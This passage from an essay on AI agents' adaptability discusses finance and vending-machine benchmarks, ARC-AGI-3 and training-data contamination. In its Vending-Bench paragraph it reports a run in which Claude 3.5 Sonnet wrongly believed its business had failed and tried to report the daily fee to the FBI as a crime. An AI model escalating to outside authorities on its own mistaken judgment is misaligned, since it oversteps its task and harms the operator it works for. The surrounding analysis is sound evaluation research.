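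An investor who adapted well would have done the reverse. The models' broad knowledge of finance didn't lead them to adjust their risk as conditions changed. However, FINSABER tested models that are now old, and beating the market is an unusually hard standard because professional investors compete to exploit the same information. An agent that orders inventory, by contrast, can notice that ships are late without having to outguess anyone.

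Vending-Bench, by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson (2025), tests how well an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried.

Results varied widely around the average. Every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck on something irrelevant, and it rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that goods had arrived when they hadn't, decided that the business had failed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The agent's own mistake about a delivery caused this failure, without any change in the rules.

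A later version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and includes late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and suppliers that go out of business. A fixed reorder point would not cope with shocks like these. But an agent's final balance depends on both its ordinary business skill and its response to the shocks. To separate the two, someone would have to run the same agent with and without the shocks, as Singh and colleagues did with the terminal tasks, and include a simple ordering program for comparison.

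### What the models have already read

Language models are trained on accounts of more wars, epidemics and market crashes than any person has read about, which can make tests of adaptation misleading. If a model trained on text from 2023 runs a simulated shop through early 2020, it may order extra toilet paper in February because its training text covers what happened in March. It would appear to cope with an unforeseen change even though its training text had described that change.

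This problem affects any trading test on past prices, but here it strengthens FINSABER's evidence against the models. They lost heavily in falling markets even though knowledge of past crashes should have helped them.

The terminal tasks have a milder version of the problem. The altered tasks are new, but the changes include wrong text encodings, missing permissions and misleading settings, which programmers have described online for decades. An agent that recognises one of these faults is applying what it already knows about that kind of fault to a new case. This is useful adaptation, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle a fault that nobody had described.

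ARC-AGI-3 uses no history or language, so practice on similar puzzles might explain the scores, but reading about past crises can't. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that such practice affected scores on the two earlier benchmarks in the series. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which benchmark it was taking. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept most of the games private and made them different from the public ones. This makes memorisation much less likely, but a company could still have trained its models on thousands of invented games of the same type.

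Researchers can also test a model on something that appeared after its training data ends. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a video game released after the model's training cutoff. The model could not have remembered the game itself, but it could have remembered the first *Slay the Spire*, and one win is weak evidence of how often it would succeed.

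A model's wide reading confounds a test only when it includes the test event. If a real embargo begins tomorrow, a model trained on accounts of a hundred earlier ones has a real advantage over a program that has data only on delivery times. This gives Premise 5 some support, because the knowledge comes from breadth. But, as in Drexler's proposal, a specialised ordering service could consult the same model. To test whether the agent running the shop must itself be general, experimenters could invent a law unlike any on record, publish it in a simulated newspaper, and compare a general agent that runs the whole shop with a narrow learner that can query a general model.
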